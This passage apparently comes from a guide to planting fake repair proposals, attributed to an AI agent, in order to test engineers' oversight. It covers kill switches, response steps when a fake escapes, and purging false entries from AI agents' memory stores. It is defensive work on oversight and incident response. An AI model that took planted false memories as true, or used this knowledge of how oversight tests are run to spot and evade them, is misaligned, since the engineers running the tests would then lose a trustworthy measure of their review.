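A second person's approval might have prevented the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. The state's emergency agency was holding a drill during a shift change. The recording that started the drill included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill", and an employee sent a real warning to the public. The day supervisor had assumed that the outgoing shift would run the drill, so wasn't in the room. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee that only this employee believed the attack was real, so requiring a second officer to agree would have stopped the alert.

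The planting tool needs protection from attackers as well as from mistakes. Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014) reports that researchers found someone could misuse an airport scanner's image-planting feature to alter what operators saw. Someone who took over the shop's tool could use it to distract the on-call engineer during an attack, or register a real repair as a fake so it never ran. The shop should give each user a separate login with a second form of identification, and alert the observer whenever anyone adds or changes an entry.

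Few people should be able to read the register. Under the European Union's rules, only people who need to know about a covert test may be told of it, and they should refer to it by a code name where possible. The Houston crime laboratory's case system has hidden the fakes from everyone outside the quality division since 2017. An examiner still recognised one, according to Hundl and colleagues, because the record of who had handled the evidence named the quality division. The shop's queue could reveal a fake in the same way if it named the planting tool as the proposer.

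### When to stop the whole programme

The withdrawal rules for proposal 4821 end only one test. The shop also needs a switch that withdraws every open fake and blocks new ones. AWS Fault Injection Service has a similar switch for chaos experiments, called the safety lever, and whoever uses it has to record a reason. According to AWS, some experiments may still be running while the lever takes effect, so the shop's switch should show when the last fake has been withdrawn.

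AWS's lever allows experiments by default, but the shop's switch should block planting until someone allows it for that day. Then, if the switch fails or nobody remembers it, the shop plants nothing.

Anyone at the shop, including an approver, should be able to stop the programme without asking for permission. These events should always stop it:

- A fake escapes, even if it does no harm.
- A marker gets past a check that should have stopped it.
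- Someone changes the pipeline, until the trials have succeeded again.
- The register is unreachable, or its entries don't match the planting tool's own log.
- A message about a test doesn't appear, or the observer can't reach someone who saw the fake.
- An engineer dismisses a real proposal as a test.
- A manager uses a result in an appraisal, which breaks the no-punishment rule.

The shop can also plan pauses. AWS (2024) suggests using its lever during sales events and product launches, when an outage would cost more than usual.

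Restarting the exercise should be harder than stopping it. After an escape or a failed check, someone other than the fake's author should write down the cause, and the shop should fix the fault and repeat the trials. Two people should then have to agree before the exercise restarts. If the cause remains unknown, as it did after NORAD's 1979 false alarm, the shop should use only the copied console.

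### The first hour after an escape

Hawaii took nearly 40 minutes to correct its false alert through the official channels. McGinnis reports that the agency's checklist had no step for telling the public that a warning was false. The shop should have its correction ready before it plants anything. These time limits are suggestions, counted from when someone first notices the escape:

| Time limit | Action | Who does it |
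|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Stop all planting and withdraw every open fake | Whoever notices |
| 2 minutes | Announce the test on the console, in the incident chat and by phone | Observer |
| 5 minutes | Ask what people and programs have done because of the fake, and save the logs | Observer |
| 15 minutes | Start undoing the effects | Incident lead, with an engineer who knows the system |
| 30 minutes | Correct every conversation with the AI agent that mentions the fix | Engineer responsible for the agent |
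| 1 hour | Search tickets, chat, documents and agent memory for copies | Author and second engineer |
| End of the day | Correct the records and tell everyone affected | Head of operations |
| 2 weeks | Repeat the search and report the cause to all approvers | Someone outside the programme |

McGinnis recommends sending a correction through the same systems that carried the false alert, and through any others available. If a colleague copied the replica switch into a ticket, the ticket needs a correction too, even if the observer has already posted one in the chat. The announcement could be:

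> Proposal 4821, to move checkout to orders-replica-2, was a test, but the checkout slowdown is real. Someone may have acted on the proposal. Please don't make this change. If you have already changed or paused anything because of the proposal, call the observer now.

How to undo the effects depends on what happened. If a colleague has frozen deployments, the incident lead only has to lift the freeze. If someone has moved checkout to the delayed replica, thirty more orders go into the wrong database every minute, so the engineer should move checkout back quickly. Nobody should reset or delete the replica afterwards, because it holds the only copy of those orders. If noticing the switch took ten minutes and reversing it took five, the shop has 450 orders to merge by hand.

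### Finding every copy

The 30-minute limit for AI conversations is based on Microsoft's agent, which summarises a conversation 30 minutes after the last message, according to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*. A correction posted before then should be included in the summary. The engineer can't rely on this alone, because the agent also saves what it learns to files during the conversation. One of these files, an overview of the customer's systems, loads at the start of every new conversation.

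The engineer should search the agent's memory for "orders-replica-2" and for phrases such as "switch checkout", because the agent may have kept the idea without the proposal number. Microsoft's agent links each automatic note to the conversation it came from, so the engineer can also start with the conversations that mentioned the fix. Facts that users asked the agent to remember are in a separate store with its own search and delete commands.

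It's best to switch off a false memory before deleting it, because investigators may need to see what the agent learned. Switching off a memory in AWS's agent doesn't delete it, and customers can also switch off a whole store of memories at once. The agent loads its "learned skills" at the start of every task, so the engineer has to check those separately. Microsoft lets users permanently delete a conversation, so the shop should save a copy before anyone does.

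Restoring an old backup can also bring back a fake. The European Union's rules require testers to plan for this, because a backup from the test period may contain their tools. If the shop restores its ticketing system from a backup made before the clean-up, it should run the search again.

The first search may well be incomplete. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Symantec initially reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, and Google found several more after a few minutes with public logs of newly issued certificates. Symantec then found another 164, as well as 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had ever registered. According to Mozilla, Symantec didn't finish identifying and revoking the certificates until March 2016, about six months after the problem came to light. Anthropic's first review of its escaped tests also missed an incident.

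Google found the extra certificates because it had a record that Symantec didn't control. The shop should likewise compare its pipeline's log with the database's log of every change. This could also reveal a switch an engineer made by hand, which the pipeline's log wouldn't contain. Someone who didn't write the fake should do the comparison.

The shop should tell customers if the escape delayed or lost their orders, and check whether a law or contract requires it to notify anyone else. It should also tell the approver, and any colleague who acted on the fake, that the test caused the mistake. Symantec fired three employees over its test certificates. If the shop punished people who had believed a fake, the next person to switch a database by hand might not report it.

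### Records that auditors can trust

After a test, the shop has to keep fakes out of its ordinary statistics without hiding them from auditors. Suppose an engineer sees eighty real proposals in a month and rejects four, or 5%. Counting one rejected fake would raise the rate to five in 81, or 6.2%, and make the AI agent's rate of bad proposals look nearly a quarter higher than it is.

Houston's quality division keeps its own record of each mock case, including the expected result, the reported result and the analyst. At the shop, approvers would see the AI agent as the proposer of 4821, but an auditor could find the real author in the register. The program that calculates the statistics can leave out every fix listed in the register, and the auditor can look up any missing number there.

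The shop should never correct a record by deleting it. If a ticket says that engineers considered moving checkout to a replica, the author should add a note that the proposal was a test and link it to the register. Each new entry in the register can include a digest of the one before it, which makes later changes to old entries easy to detect. The shop should also store the latest digest where the programme's staff can't edit it, because they could otherwise hide a change by recalculating the whole chain. Google similarly demanded an outside audit of whether staff could alter or delete Symantec's logs. A complete register also spares the shop a review like the one in which Linux developers rechecked 435 old changes.

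Even though fakes are excluded from the count of proposals, the shop should still count the harm they cause. If a fake delays a repair, the shop should include the extra minutes in the length of the outage. If an engineer moves checkout to the replica because of a fake and the shop loses orders, it should count the loss as a real incident and record the test as the cause.
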